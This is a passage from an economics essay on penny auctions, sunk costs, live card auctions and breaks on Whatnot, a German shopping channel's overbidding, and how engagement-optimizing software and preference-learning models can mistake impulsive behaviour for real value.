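If auctions ended more often than this, bidding would be profitable, so people would bid more and the auctions would last longer. If they ended less often, bids would lose money and sensible people would stop. *h* doesn't depend on the number of bidders. With 11 bidders, each of the ten who aren't leading should bid about 39 percent of the time, and with 21, each of the twenty who aren't leading should bid about 22 percent of the time. The chance that nobody bids is 0.75 percent in both cases.

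As the price rises, winning is worth less and the auction should become more likely to end. If each bid raises the price by 15 cents, a $100 prize costs $45 after 300 bids. The chance of the auction ending is then the 75-cent bidding fee divided by the $55 gain from winning, or 1.4 percent. After 600 bids, the chance is 7.5 percent. Soon after 660 bids, winning is worth less than the fee, so nobody should bid.

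A site that breaks even on average will lose money on most of its auctions. In the fixed-price example, 63 percent of auctions end within 133 bids and bring in less than $100. Someone looking through the finished auctions would see many real bargains and a few very long auctions that covered the losses.

### What bidders paid

Augenblick collected data on 166,000 Swoopo auctions from 2005 to 2009 and valued the items at Amazon's price when Amazon sold them. Swoopo's profit margin averaged about 51 percent of an item's value, and its profit over the period totaled about $26 million, even though it lost money on slightly more than half of the auctions.

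Bidders may have valued some of the consumer goods above or below Amazon's price, but the value of cash is not in doubt. In more than 2,000 auctions for cash payments, Swoopo's revenue averaged 204 percent of the face value. Bidders overpaid as a group, even though many winners got a bargain, so comparing the winner's bill with a posted price, as Lee and Malmendier did on eBay, would miss most of the loss.

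The losses also grew as an auction went on. In auctions where the price stayed at zero or rose by 15 cents a bid (93 percent of the total), the chance of ending started close to the break-even rate and then fell further and further below it. Late in a long auction, a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average. For a $100 prize at a fixed price of zero, that means about one late bid in 500 won, when bidders needed one in 133 to break even.

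### Sunk costs or a taste for gambling

One explanation is that bidders like risk. A penny auction bid is a lot like a lottery ticket, and many people buy lottery tickets knowing they lose money on average. Bidders may also get extra pleasure from winning. Or they may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing to bid because of money they have already spent and can't get back.

Augenblick separates these explanations by when the losses occur. A bidder who likes risk or enjoys winning should accept an equally poor return from the first bid onward if the price stays fixed. A bidder influenced by sunk costs has spent nothing at the start, so their expected return should begin near break-even and fall as they spend more. In his model, someone who has placed *s* bids, each costing *c*, acts as if a prize worth *v* were worth *v* + *θsc*, where *θ* measures how strongly past spending affects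 them.

This table gives the average return on a 75-cent bid for a $100 prize whose price stays at zero. The third column assumes that winning is worth an extra $25 to everyone. The last column uses Augenblick's estimate that each extra dollar of the bidders' combined spending affected bidding about as much as adding 8 cents to the prize.

| Bids so far | No bias | Pleasure in winning | Sunk costs |
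|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75¢ | 60¢ | 75¢ |
| 500 | 75¢ | 60¢ | 58¢ |
| 1,000 | 75¢ | 60¢ | 47¢ |
| 3,000 | 75¢ | 60¢ | 27¢ |

After 1,000 bids, for example, the bidders have together spent $750. They act as if the prize were worth $160, so the chance that a bid ends the auction is 0.75/160, and a 75-cent bid for the $100 prize returns 47 cents on average.

The real returns mostly followed the pattern in the last column, but sunk costs can't fully explain them. When each bid raised the price by only a cent, returns were already poor at the start, before anyone had spent much. Platt, Price and Tappen, who also studied Swoopo, found that a model with risk-seeking bidders and some flexibility in how much they valued each item could fit when auctions ended. They concluded that risk-seeking was an important source of the profits. When Augenblick estimated all three causes together, each contributed,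 and allowing for a taste for risk hardly changed the sunk-cost estimate. People could easily start bidding because they like to gamble and continue because of the money they have already spent.

Returns could also fall without any sunk-cost fallacy if some auctions include a stubborn bidder who always bids too much. Those auctions last longer, so most late bids come from them, and late returns look worse even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Augenblick therefore used records of 13 million bids to compare the same person in different auctions. When the amount a person had spent in an auction doubled, their chance of leaving it after a given bid fell by about 1.9 percentage points. Money they had recently spent in other auctions made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that they were just in a mood to spend.

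They may still have wanted a particular item more on some days than on others. Augenblick accepts this and suggests settling the question with an experiment in which a site randomly sets the fee after a person has bid. Field experiments on sunk costs elsewhere have disagreed. In one, theatergoers who paid full price for season tickets went to more plays than those who got a surprise discount. In another, Zambians who got a surprise discount on a chemical for cleaning drinking water used it just as much as those who didn't. It seems well established that Swoopo's bidders grew more persistent as they spent more, but somewhat less certain that the spending caused this.

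The site's records showed that people who had placed only a few bids in an auction had more than a 10 percent chance of leaving after their next bid, compared with less than 1 percent for those who had placed hundreds. Bids became a worse deal the longer people stayed, but an engineer who saw only those figures might conclude that the auction became more enjoyable.

### A revolving door of new bidders

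Wang and Xu studied nearly the full history of BigDeal, with more than 22 million bids by over 200,000 people between November 2009 and August 2011. Most new bidders tried a few auctions, lost some money and left for good within about a week. A very small group of skilled bidders won most of the auctions and made substantial profits. One sign of skill was waiting until the last seconds of the countdown to bid, because someone else might pay to keep the auction going first.

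BigDeal therefore needed a steady supply of beginners to make more than a normal profit. Wang and Xu call this a revolving door.

Wang and Xu disagree with Augenblick about how people learn. Augenblick found that beginners on Swoopo lost about 60 cents of every 75-cent bid, while people with tens of thousands of bids made a slight profit, and interpreted this as slow learning. Wang and Xu point out that an average over all of BigDeal's bidders would also suggest slow learning, with people needing nearly 200 auctions to become profitable. But the skilled bidders had made money from their first few auctions, and the experienced but unskilled ones never improved. The average improved mostly because people who were losing money left. Augenblick did compare people with their own earlier results, so some bidders probably got better, but most seem to have learned to quit much faster than they learned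 to bid well.

The experience of regular users is therefore a poor guide to how a site affects the people who try it. A survey of BigDeal's regulars would have reached its skilled winners and some persistent losers, but few of the beginners who lost money and left.

Most sites eventually added rules that limited the harm to bidders. BigDeal barred anyone from winning more than 10 auctions in 30 days, which kept experts from winning everything. It also let losing bidders put their fees toward buying the item at a posted price. One person spent $800.25 on 1,067 bids for an iPad and lost, but could still buy one by paying another $99.74, the rest of the $899.99 posted price.

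The option also makes continued bidding sensible for someone who would happily have bought the iPad at that price, because the bids cost them nothing extra.

### Live auctions on Whatnot

Fast auctions have since become a much bigger business in live video. On Whatnot, an American shopping app founded in 2019, sellers auction one item after another on live shows while viewers bid and chat. According to Value Added Resource's *Whatnot Raises $545 Million At $20 Billion Valuation*, live sales exceeded $8 billion in 2025, and the company says more than 650,000 people are joining each week. A December 2025 *Guardian* article, carried by Magzter, compares the app to a cross between eBay and a television shopping channel and reports that some users felt hooked on its rapid, game-like buying.

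A bid extends the countdown in a standard Whatnot auction but not in a "sudden death" one, according to *How does Whatnot work?*, a guide from the software vendor Accio. The standard auctions therefore have a soft close.

Unlike a penny auction site, Whatnot charges nothing for a losing bid. Sellers pay it 8 percent of each US sale plus a payment processing fee, and it also sells advertising, according to *Whatnot Ads Increase Effective Take*, from the investment research site Sacra. A bidding contest that raises the price of a card from $40 to $50 adds 80 cents to the commission. Persistence can therefore benefit Whatnot only if it leads to higher prices or more purchases.

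These shows combine a fast clock with visible human rivals, conditions that raised bids by a few percent in laboratory clock auctions. Comparing Whatnot's prices with recent prices for the same cards in slower auctions could show whether these conditions also raise bids on Whatnot, but only for sales where viewers know which card they are bidding on.

### Paying for a chance at a card

In a "break", buyers pay for a share of a sealed box of trading cards before the seller opens it on camera. ESPN's *Could box breaking be considered gambling or a lottery?* explains the main versions. In some breaks, each buyer chooses a slot, such as all the New York Yankees cards in the box, and popular teams cost more. In a randomized break, everyone pays the same and gets a team at random. A "repack" contains cards that someone has taken out of their original packaging and repackaged, often with a stated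 minimum and maximum value.

The prizes can be enormous. In 2019, someone paid $50 for a random slot in a box of basketball cards, was assigned the Dallas Mavericks, and received a one-of-a-kind rookie card of the star player Luka Dončić. A less rare version sold for $780,000 two years later. But most buyers receive cards worth a fraction of what they paid.

Rob Veres, a California card dealer who refuses to run breaks, gave ESPN an example of the markup. Thirty slots at $50 each bring in $1,500 for a box that costs $1,100 in the dealer's shop, so each buyer pays $50 for an average of $36.67 worth of the box. Veres also says 85 percent of people in breaks lose money, though this is one competitor's estimate. The extra $13.33 may buy some entertainment, and it lets people who can't afford a whole box take part. Buying the box in a shop avoids the breaker's markup, but it is still a gamble.

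Live auctions and breaks often appear in the same show, and a seller can auction the slots in a break. Distinguishing them is still useful because people can lose money in them for different reasons.

| | Penny auction | Live auction of one card | Randomized break |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer may get | A known item or nothing | A known card or nothing | A random share of a box |
| What decides it | Whether others keep bidding | Who bids the most | The draw and the contents of the box |
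| Cost of an unlucky result | The fees for every bid | Nothing | The slot price, less any cards received |

Augenblick notes that a penny auction also resembles a lottery, since many people lose a little and one wins a lot, but that its outcome depends partly on skill and involves no outside source of chance. Skill plays no part in a random draw for a team.

A slower clock might help someone who bids too much for a known card, but it would do little for someone who misjudges the odds in a break. That person would benefit more from a record of what past slots cost and what the cards in them were worth. The record could also help test whether sunk costs affect bidding, by showing whether people pay more for their next slot after losing money earlier in the same show.

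A platform can offer live auctions while restricting breaks. The resale company StockX did so when it added sports cards to its live auctions in October 2026, according to *StockX Live Expands Into Sports Trading Cards, Adds Seller & Bidding Features* (Morton, 2026). Fanatics Live, another competitor, allows breaks but bans wheels, dice rolls and random results from outside services.

### The claims against Whatnot

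In March 2026 the lawyer Paul Lesko announced 15 arbitration claims against Whatnot and said 15 more would follow (Sports Illustrated, *Whatnot faces legal challenges over breaking practices*). A private arbitrator, not a court, decides such claims. They allege that Whatnot's randomized breaks and repacks violate contest, lottery and sweepstakes law (Bates, 2026, *Whatnot lawsuit could mean big trouble for breakers, help protect collectors*). They also allege racketeering (cllct, *Paul Lesko explains why he is taking on Whatnot in court*).

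By the time of ESPN's article, the claims covered nearly 70 customers, who allege that sellers use wheels, dice and playing cards to decide what buyers get, that this breaks California's ban on lotteries, and that Whatnot encourages compulsive spending. Lesko also told ESPN that the stated values of repacks were far from recent sale prices, and that his clients had spent more than $252 million on the platform. If that figure covers only those 70 people, they spent an average of about $3.6 million each. They may not be typical Whatnot buyers, but their spending could still help explain where some of the revenue comes from.

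Whatnot "absolutely" rejects the complaint's description of its business. It says that it bans gambling and strictly enforces the ban, that breaks are a long-standing part of collecting, and that only 4 percent of its sellers run them. The 4 percent figure is hard to assess without knowing how much those sellers sell. They could account for a large share of sales, just as a small group of bidders set many of the Cashflow prices.

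A separate lawsuit from July 2025 accuses Whatnot and Fanatics Live of running unlicensed lotteries and failing to pay the required taxes. The plaintiffs sued under a California law that lets private citizens bring such a case on the state's behalf. California declined to take over the case, a decision that does not settle whether the accusations are true. The plaintiffs had until August 2026 to decide whether to continue alone.

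The lawyers ESPN interviewed disagreed about how strong such cases are. Rick Trachok, who teaches law at Berkeley, said gambling requires a wager, an element of chance and a prize, and that breaks could qualify. Armen Vartian, who specializes in collectibles law, advises breakers to give every buyer something, since otherwise the sale could count as a lottery. Whatnot requires at least one card per customer. People have long bought sealed packs hoping for a valuable card, and Jeff Ifrah, a gaming lawyer, said it has been hard to prove in court that collecting is gambling.

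ESPN reported that the arbitration was due to begin by mid-July 2026. At the end of August, ON360's *Digital Card ‘Repacks’ Draw Billions in Sales* (2026) still described Whatnot and Fanatics as facing claims that their breaks are illegal lotteries. These remain allegations, and the arbitrations may never give the public a clear answer. ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms of service, notes that Whatnot's terms rule out a court judgment and make it harder to challenge the company's conduct in public. Even a ruling would settle only whether breaks are legal, which would not show whether they are good for buyers.

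### Limits that users set for themselves

In 2025, Whatnot introduced controls that let users see how much time and money they spend, and set reminders or limits. According to its help page, a limit lasts for one calendar week or month, after which the user has to set a new one. Once a user reaches a limit, neither they nor customer support can remove it until the period ends.

Users can exceed Whatnot's spending limit. In the company's example, someone with a $1,000 limit who has spent $900 can still make a $150 purchase, and is blocked only after that. Bids placed in advance can exceed the limit by much more. Suppose a user sets a weekly limit of $250, enters maximum bids of $100 on six cards, and is leading on all of them at $10. Whatnot counts $60 toward the limit. If rivals then push all six bids to their maximum, the user owes $600 and can't cancel the purchases on the grounds that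 they exceeded the limit.

Whatnot says it can't check every limit against every bid in real time. That is a reasonable explanation when a user exceeds a limit by one live purchase, but a weaker one for advance bids, because the company knows the maximum as soon as the user enters it. But counting every maximum in full against the limit could block someone who bids on six cards hoping to win one.

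Users can also raise or delete a limit at any time before they reach it by entering a PIN. Someone who has spent $240 of a $250 limit can change it to $500 in the middle of a show. Whatnot could use its records of these changes to measure how often this happens, though that would not establish whether the limits reduce spending.

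## Whether learning and the platform's own interest protect users

Spending limits would matter less if people learned to protect themselves, or if companies lost money by exploiting them. Many economists expect both. *Fishing for fools* (Malmendier and Szeidl, 2020) disputes this view but states it fairly, citing 1950s work by George Stigler and Gary Becker.

Someone who overpays for a board game at auction loses money, which is a good reason to check the shop price next time. Someone who keeps overpaying will eventually stop bidding. That leaves mostly careful bidders, whose bids set the price. The platform earns far more from a customer who comes back for years than from one inflated sale, so it has reason to fix a bad sale before the customer notices. If all this is right, platforms need little supervision, and an outsider who intervened might mostly disrupt things people enjoy.

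Learning gives users some protection. *Bidding behavior and experience in internet auctions* (Pownall and Wolk, 2013) followed the same people through repeated art auctions and found that taking part in more than ten lowered their average bids by up to 26 percent. Most beginners on the penny auction site BigDeal gave up within about a week.

### How far experience goes

The median bidder in van Oldeniel and colleagues' Dutch data took part in only three auctions, not ten, so the researchers measured improvement in an unusually committed minority. Even for this group, they conclude only that experience can reduce biases, perhaps without eliminating them.

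People can also forget what they learned, or learn the wrong thing. Schäfer and Schulten, in *Managing Bidder Learning in Retail Auctions*, describe earlier research on fees. Credit card holders who had paid a fee one month paid less in fees the next, but the effect faded quickly. Some bank customers who had paid for exceeding their plan's allowance switched to plans with larger allowances and then paid more each month than before.

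Those customers could at least see from their bills what had happened. Schäfer and Schulten's own study is about a company that could control whether its customers got the bad news.

### A shop with two prices

The company is a German shopping channel that runs auctions on television and online 20 hours a day. Each auction sells many units of one product. The price starts high and falls, and viewers claim units at the current price until none are left. Every buyer then pays the lowest successful bid. The channel's online shop sells the same products at a posted price, so an overbid here means a bid above that price.

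Suppose the channel is auctioning 50 watches that cost €30 in its shop, and Eva claims one at €34. If the last watch goes for €32, every buyer pays €32, so Eva pays €2 too much. If it goes for €26, she pays €26 and her overbid costs her nothing. Her bid is the same in both cases, so whether she overpays depends on what other people bid.

Schäfer and Schulten collected 8.48 million bids by about 280,000 people in more than 69,000 auctions between October 2016 and January 2019. In the first year and a half, 17 percent of bids were overbids, and 23 percent of those led the bidder to overpay, by an average of €2.50.

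The researchers took each person's first overbid and, over the next 90 days, compared people whose overbid had led them to overpay with people whose overbid had not. This comparison is fair if the two groups differ only in luck. But some people may prefer products whose auctions tend to end above the posted price, so the researchers also controlled for things like the product category and each person's past bidding.

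After overpaying, people made 11.7 percent fewer overbids than they otherwise would have (0.19 fewer, from an expected 1.62) and 4.2 percent fewer bids below the posted price (0.29 fewer, from an expected 6.85). Someone who leaves the channel stops making both kinds of bid, while someone who has learned to check the shop price gives up only the overbids. The drop in lower bids therefore suggests that overpaying drove away 4.2 percent of these customers. The other 7.5 points of the drop in overbids come from people who stayed but stopped overbidding (the paper's introduction gives 7.2 percent).

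So people did learn from overpaying, but it changed the behaviour of fewer than one customer in eight.

Perhaps the people who kept overbidding had nothing to learn. A viewer who bid €34 was sure of getting a watch, and 77 percent of the time the final price was no higher than the shop's, so overbidding could be a sensible gamble. Schäfer and Schulten argue that the change in behaviour afterwards doesn't fit existing theories of sensible overbidding. That seems right for the people who changed, since someone who understood the gamble would have little reason to stop after one unlucky result, but it applies less to those who carried on.

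### When exploitation stops paying

The average customer spent €360 a year, and the channel's gross margin was about 25.6 percent, so a customer was worth roughly €92 a year to it. An overpayment brought in an extra €2.50. If a customer who leaves would otherwise have stayed for one more year, overpaying costs the channel money once the share of affected customers who leave is above

2.50 / (360 × 0.256) = 2.7 percent

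The estimated share was 4.2 percent, above the 2.7 percent threshold, so the channel was apparently hurting itself. The real threshold may be lower, because many customers would have stayed longer than a year. Some may also have returned the overpriced item and bought it again from the shop, leaving the channel with the cost of the return and no extra revenue.

The estimate of how many people left is imprecise, though. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 7.8 percent, which includes the threshold. The direct estimate of lost sales is also imprecise. Overpaying reduced a customer's spending by €9.95 over 90 days, with a standard error of €4.85, and the channel would be worse off if it lost more than €9.77 in sales. There were further losses in the following 90 days. Exploitation was probably unprofitable, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove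 it.

The threshold also depends only on the customers who leave. A customer who learns to stop bidding at the posted price no longer overpays, but the company would also lose those future overpayments if it prevented them. Learning therefore gives the company no reason to change unless it expects customers to leave altogether.

### What the channel did

In May 2018 the share of bids that ended in overpaying fell from 3.9 percent to about 0.1 percent, and overbids fell from 17 to 9.3 percent of all bids. Managers told the researchers that they had done this by having an off-screen director add stock when an auction was in danger of ending above the posted price. The director can see the number of viewers and the revenue minute by minute. If the channel offers 70 watches in Eva's auction instead of 50, the price has to fall further before they all sell.

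The researchers couldn't see how many units the channel had originally planned to sell, so this explanation depends partly on what the managers said. It is plausible because posted prices didn't change at the time. The managers also knew that overpaying upset people, because some who had overpaid called the hotline to complain.

After the period covered by the data, the channel changed its policy again under a new chief executive. It raised its posted prices and started every auction below them, which made overbidding impossible. In Schäfer and Schulten's example, an item has a posted price of €30, and its auction starts at €20 and ends at €12. The shop then sells it for €15 for the next 24 hours.

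Both policies eliminate overpaying as the researchers measured it. Adding stock does so by lowering the price people pay, but raising the posted price may only change what they compare that price with. If the shop price of Eva's watch rises from €30 to €45 and she still pays €32 at auction, she goes from overpaying by €2 to apparently saving €13. She has also lost the chance to buy it from the shop for €30 that day. Nobody has published data from after this change, so it isn't known whether customers ended up paying more.

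Even adding stock had a drawback, because some people had learned to check the shop price from overpaying. After May 2018 about 9 percent of bids were still overbids, but only 1.5 percent of those led to overpaying. That hardly matters on this channel, where an overbid now cost about 4 cents on average and may have been a good way to make sure of a unit. But a customer who keeps overbidding on a site where winners pay their own bid has had no warning, and the channel could stop adding stock at any time.

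I still think the extra stock was clearly good for customers, since people who aren't overpaying have less need to learn how to avoid it. But it protects them only while the policy lasts.

### Why fewer complaints prove little

If the channel's managers had judged their success by calls to the hotline, both policies would probably have looked like improvements. Customers who can't see a lower price have little reason to complain, even if they are paying too much.

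Complaints can also fall because unhappy customers leave. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 customers regret their purchases, and 40 of those 100 leave. The share with regrets falls from 10 percent to 6.25 percent, although the site hasn't treated anybody better. A survey of current customers would likewise miss the newcomers who left eBay's auctions after losing to a snipe.

Testing whether the gap between what people do and what is good for them has closed requires comparing what customers pay with a price the company can't adjust, and counting the people who left. Rules about posted prices can help with that comparison. In Germany, for example, a company that advertises a discount must have offered the higher price for long enough. Schäfer and Schulten suggest that if regulators prevent companies from hiding overpayment behind inflated posted prices, companies that want to keep their customers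 will have to charge them less.

### When buyers abandon a format

Buyers can also put pressure on an entire sales format. Posted prices rose from 21 percent of eBay's sales by value in 2005 to 52 percent by 2009, counting only plain auctions and posted-price sales. *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* (Einav, Farronato and colleagues, 2016) shows that most of this change happened within the same categories of goods and types of seller, so new kinds of products or sellers can't explain much of it.

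When one seller had listed the same item both at auction and at a posted price, the auctions in 2003 ended 4.7 percent below the posted price on average. By 2009 the difference was 16.5 percent, so sellers had much less reason to hold auctions.

Buyers might have found better alternatives elsewhere, or they might have come to like auctions less. Better alternatives reduce what people will pay whether at auction or at a posted price, while a dislike of auctions reduces only what they will pay at auction, so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately. They found that the hassle of an auction was equivalent to 7.6 percent of an item's typical price in 2003 and 16.3 percent in 2009. This increase mattered about two to four times as much as competition from alternatives in making posted prices more profitable, depending on the year used for the calculation. For standard goods such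 as electronics, competition played a bigger part than it did overall, and the two effects were roughly similar.

The researchers also surveyed 15 long-time sellers. Eleven agreed that buyers had preferred auctions ten years earlier, and only five agreed that buyers still did. One wrote that buyers "just want to buy at a good price and be done".

This is good evidence that buyers can push out a format without a regulator's help, but weak evidence that they do so because the format harms them. The auctions in these comparisons were cheaper on average, and the discount grew as people abandoned them. People who bought more than 100 items a year used auctions more than occasional buyers did, and paid 20 percent less than the posted price at auction, compared with 12 percent less for occasional buyers. The estimated hassle measures only how much less buyers will pay at auction, so it could in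 principle include the wariness of people who had overpaid in the past. But the sellers talked mostly about speed, convenience and lost novelty. If auctions had become more fun instead, the same pressure would have encouraged sellers to keep them, even if bidders were overpaying.

### When sellers prefer auctions

Malmendier and Szeidl argue that sellers may choose auctions *because* some people overbid. Suppose a lamp is worth $10 to each of five buyers, but each has some chance of getting carried away and thinking it is worth $13. In a second-price auction, the price is $13 if at least two of them get carried away and $10 otherwise. A seller who posts a price can charge $10 and be sure of a sale, or charge $13 and sell only if at least one of them gets carried away. This is what the seller can expect to earn:

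| Chance that a buyer gets carried away | Auction | Best posted price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.24 | $10.00 |
| 20% | $10.79 | $10.00 |
| 30% | $11.42 | $10.82 |
| 50% | $12.44 | $12.59 |

When few buyers get carried away, posting a price of $13 is too risky, but an auction still earns extra when two of them happen to bid against each other. If an auction costs 50 cents more to run, the seller will still choose it in the 20 and 30 percent cases. In the 20 percent case that 50 cents is wasted, because the lamp would also have sold at a posted price of $10 to somebody who values it just as much. The seller also has reason to spend money attracting more bidders, since a sixth bidder would add about 25 cents to the expected price.

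The evidence that real sellers think this way is thin, and Malmendier and Szeidl call it suggestive. On one day in 2008, auctions made up 93 percent of eBay's stamp listings but only 37 percent of its listings for cell phones and similar devices. Buyers may be more likely to get carried away over stamps, but stamps are also harder to price, which is the ordinary reason for holding an auction. The evidence that sellers try to draw in extra bidders is better. In New South Wales, quoting low prices for homes at auction attracted bidders so effectively that it led to a law against it.

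Rising hassle helps explain why eBay's sellers moved away from auctions, even if auctions profit from overbidders. In the lamp example's 20 percent case, the auction earns 79 cents more than the posted price. Hassle at the 2003 level would lower everyone's bid by 76 cents, leaving the auction just ahead. At the 2009 level, it would lower bids by $1.63, and the seller would do better to post a price. The lamp's numbers are invented, so the close result in 2003 is a coincidence. This shift could happen even if the overbidders learned nothing.

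In Malmendier and Szeidl's model the seller makes only one sale, so the seller loses nothing by upsetting the buyer. Someone selling one board game on eBay is in roughly the same position. If the buyer later discovers the cheaper listing and gives up on auctions, eBay and its other sellers lose the future business. The shopping channel was both the seller and the platform, so it bore that loss itself. It also sold many units at once, so two overbidders alone couldn't push up the price. Schäfer and Schulten conclude that sellers have more reason to use this kind of format when overpaying drives customers away.

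### When self-interest is enough

By the channel's own numbers, overpaying drove away an estimated 4.2 percent of the people affected, and the channel lost money only if more than 2.7 percent left. Its interest in protecting customers could therefore have disappeared if somewhat fewer had left.

A platform's own interest protects customers from overpaying only if they find out quickly that they paid too much and can easily leave. The channel's customers could look up the posted price in the same shop. If half of those who left had never noticed that they overpaid, only 2.1 percent would have left, and letting people overpay would have been profitable. The result would have been the same if they had noticed but half of them had nowhere else to shop.

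For its own interest to protect users, the company also has to value their future purchases. If the average customer had spent €40 a year instead of €360, the channel could have driven away up to 24 percent of the people who overpaid and still gained overall.

Finally, the platform's own interest protects users only if lost customers are hard to replace. At a loss of 4.2 percent, the channel would have profited from customers' overpaying if it could recruit an equally good customer for less than about €60. BigDeal's beginners learned quickly and left freely, but the site could still profit as long as new ones kept signing up.

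## How a system trained on behaviour comes to exploit it

The shopping channel's managers knew that overpaying upset their customers. A platform whose software learns from users' behaviour what to show them can also come to profit from their mistakes without its staff noticing.

Suppose an auction site lets software decide how many seconds each late bid adds to the clock. The site logs every sale, including the length of the extension and the number of bids. Engineers train a model on this log to predict the number of bids, and it predicts more bids when the extension is short. An optimizer, a program that chooses the setting with the highest prediction, therefore chooses short extensions. People bid more, and their bids enter the log for the next round of training.

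This can happen without anyone intending harm. The engineers may believe that more bids mean happier bidders, and the model may contain nothing about why people bid. If short extensions bring in more bids by making people panic, the software will still use them.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such systems favor impulsive behaviour. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict, and an optimizer can only use what the model predicts. This is plausible as a tendency, though some considered behaviour, such as buying the same coffee every month, is also very predictable.

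A system that responds to behaviour it has influenced can also magnify chance events. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do well early became more visible and gained more downloads. Popularity varied widely between identical runs, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success. The same feedback can make attempts to help users backfire. On one short-video platform, a campaign reminding people to sleep increased late-night use, which *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes to what the recommender learned from people's responses.

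### Two selves and one session length

Even a platform that wants only to make its users happy can misread what they want if it sees only what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

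The paper models a user who scrolls through a stream of items and has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*. If it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The paper calls *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*, which measures how long the content stays worthwhile. With each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

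A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second, only impulse keeps the user there. It lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

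The platform sees the first number but not the second. Here is what happens to both when the content changes, with *W* set at 1:

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Better | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

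Making content either better or more moreish doubles the length of a visit, from two items to four. Welfare more than doubles when the content is better and halves when it is more moreish, but the platform can't tell which has happened from session lengths alone.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when impulse plays no part, because content can be padded. A video site might replace one good repair video with a series of five thin ones, and people would watch all five because they still need to fix the tap. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish or stay worthwhile for longer while giving less value per item.

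Moreishness isn't always bad, because people often value the content they find hard to put down. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, while *q* stays at 0.5. A small increase in *p* from zero raises both engagement and welfare. Welfare is highest when *p* is about 0.29 and people consume 2.4 items per visit. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.85, when people consume 7.7 items and gain nothing. Engineers who checked the early changes with a careful survey would find that engagement and welfare rose together, and could then keep increasing engagement long after welfare had started to fall.

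If *p* goes any higher, the reflective self decides that visiting isn't worth it and the user quits. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then fall to zero.

The model assumes that people know themselves unusually well. They foresee how much time a visit will take and stay away if it isn't worth it, so their welfare can't fall below zero on average. Beginners on penny auction sites lacked this foresight, and real users who underestimate *p* could keep returning to something that harms them. On the other hand, the model gives no value to anything a person consumes on impulse after the reflective self has had enough, and someone who enjoys an evening of mindless browsing could reasonably object to that.

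### Inferring preferences from choices

Many AI systems learn from choices between options, which contain more information than the length of a visit. To turn choices into preferences, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people choose better options more often, but with random error:

chance of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

*R* is how good each option is for the person, and *β* is how consistently they choose the better one. With *β* at 1, a person chooses A 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is better by 2. The developers use the formula in reverse, so if people choose A 73 percent of the time, the system scores A higher by 1. Chatbot developers use the same formula to train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Standard methods treat *β* as one fixed number for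 the noise in all the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, although picking the option with the highest estimate brings back the winner's curse. Consistent errors remain, so if people make the same mistake 88 times out of 100, the formula treats it as a preference with a strength of 2.

The formula can even go wrong when most people choose correctly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three options, where A is better than B and B is better than C. Suppose these are answers from a chatbot. C has an obvious mistake that B avoids, while A's advantages over both are real but hard to notice. If people compare each pair 100 times, the results might be:

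| Comparison | Wins for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 |
| A against C | 60 |
| B against C | 88 |

A, the better answer, wins most of its comparisons with B and most of its comparisons with C. But when people compare every pair equally often, the standard method ranks options by total wins. It therefore puts B first, with 128 wins (40 against A and 88 against C) to A's 120. Collecting more comparisons would only make that ranking more certain.

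Xing also looked for signs of this in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Giving each chatbot a single score could not fully explain the votes, whatever the scores were. But the mismatch was small and could have come from pooling different people and questions rather than from inattention.

### How a countdown gets credit for creating value

Bidding fever is a consistent error of this kind, if it is an error. Suppose that bids on a site follow this rule:

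bid = value + fever × time pressure + random error

A trading card is worth $40 to the average bidder. With a 60-second countdown, people bid $40 on average. With a 10-second countdown, auction fever raises the average bid by $1.20, or 3 percent, about as much as a fast clock raised bids in the laboratory.

The site's engineers leave out the fever term and assume that a bid is value plus random error. Their model can then fit the data only by treating the card as more valuable when the countdown is short. It estimates that the card is worth $41.20 in a fast sale, so the software recommends fast sales to people who like cards. It also estimates that each second removed from the countdown adds 2.4 cents of value, so an optimizer will choose the shortest countdown the site allows. Data from a million more sales would make the 2.4-cent estimate more precise but would not show that fever caused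 the effect.

The feedback loop makes this mistake harder to find. Once every sale uses the 10-second countdown, new log entries include no slow sales for comparison. The average bid is $41.20, so the card appears to be worth that much. An engineer who later suspected auction fever and added the missing term couldn't estimate it from those sales, because time pressure no longer varies.

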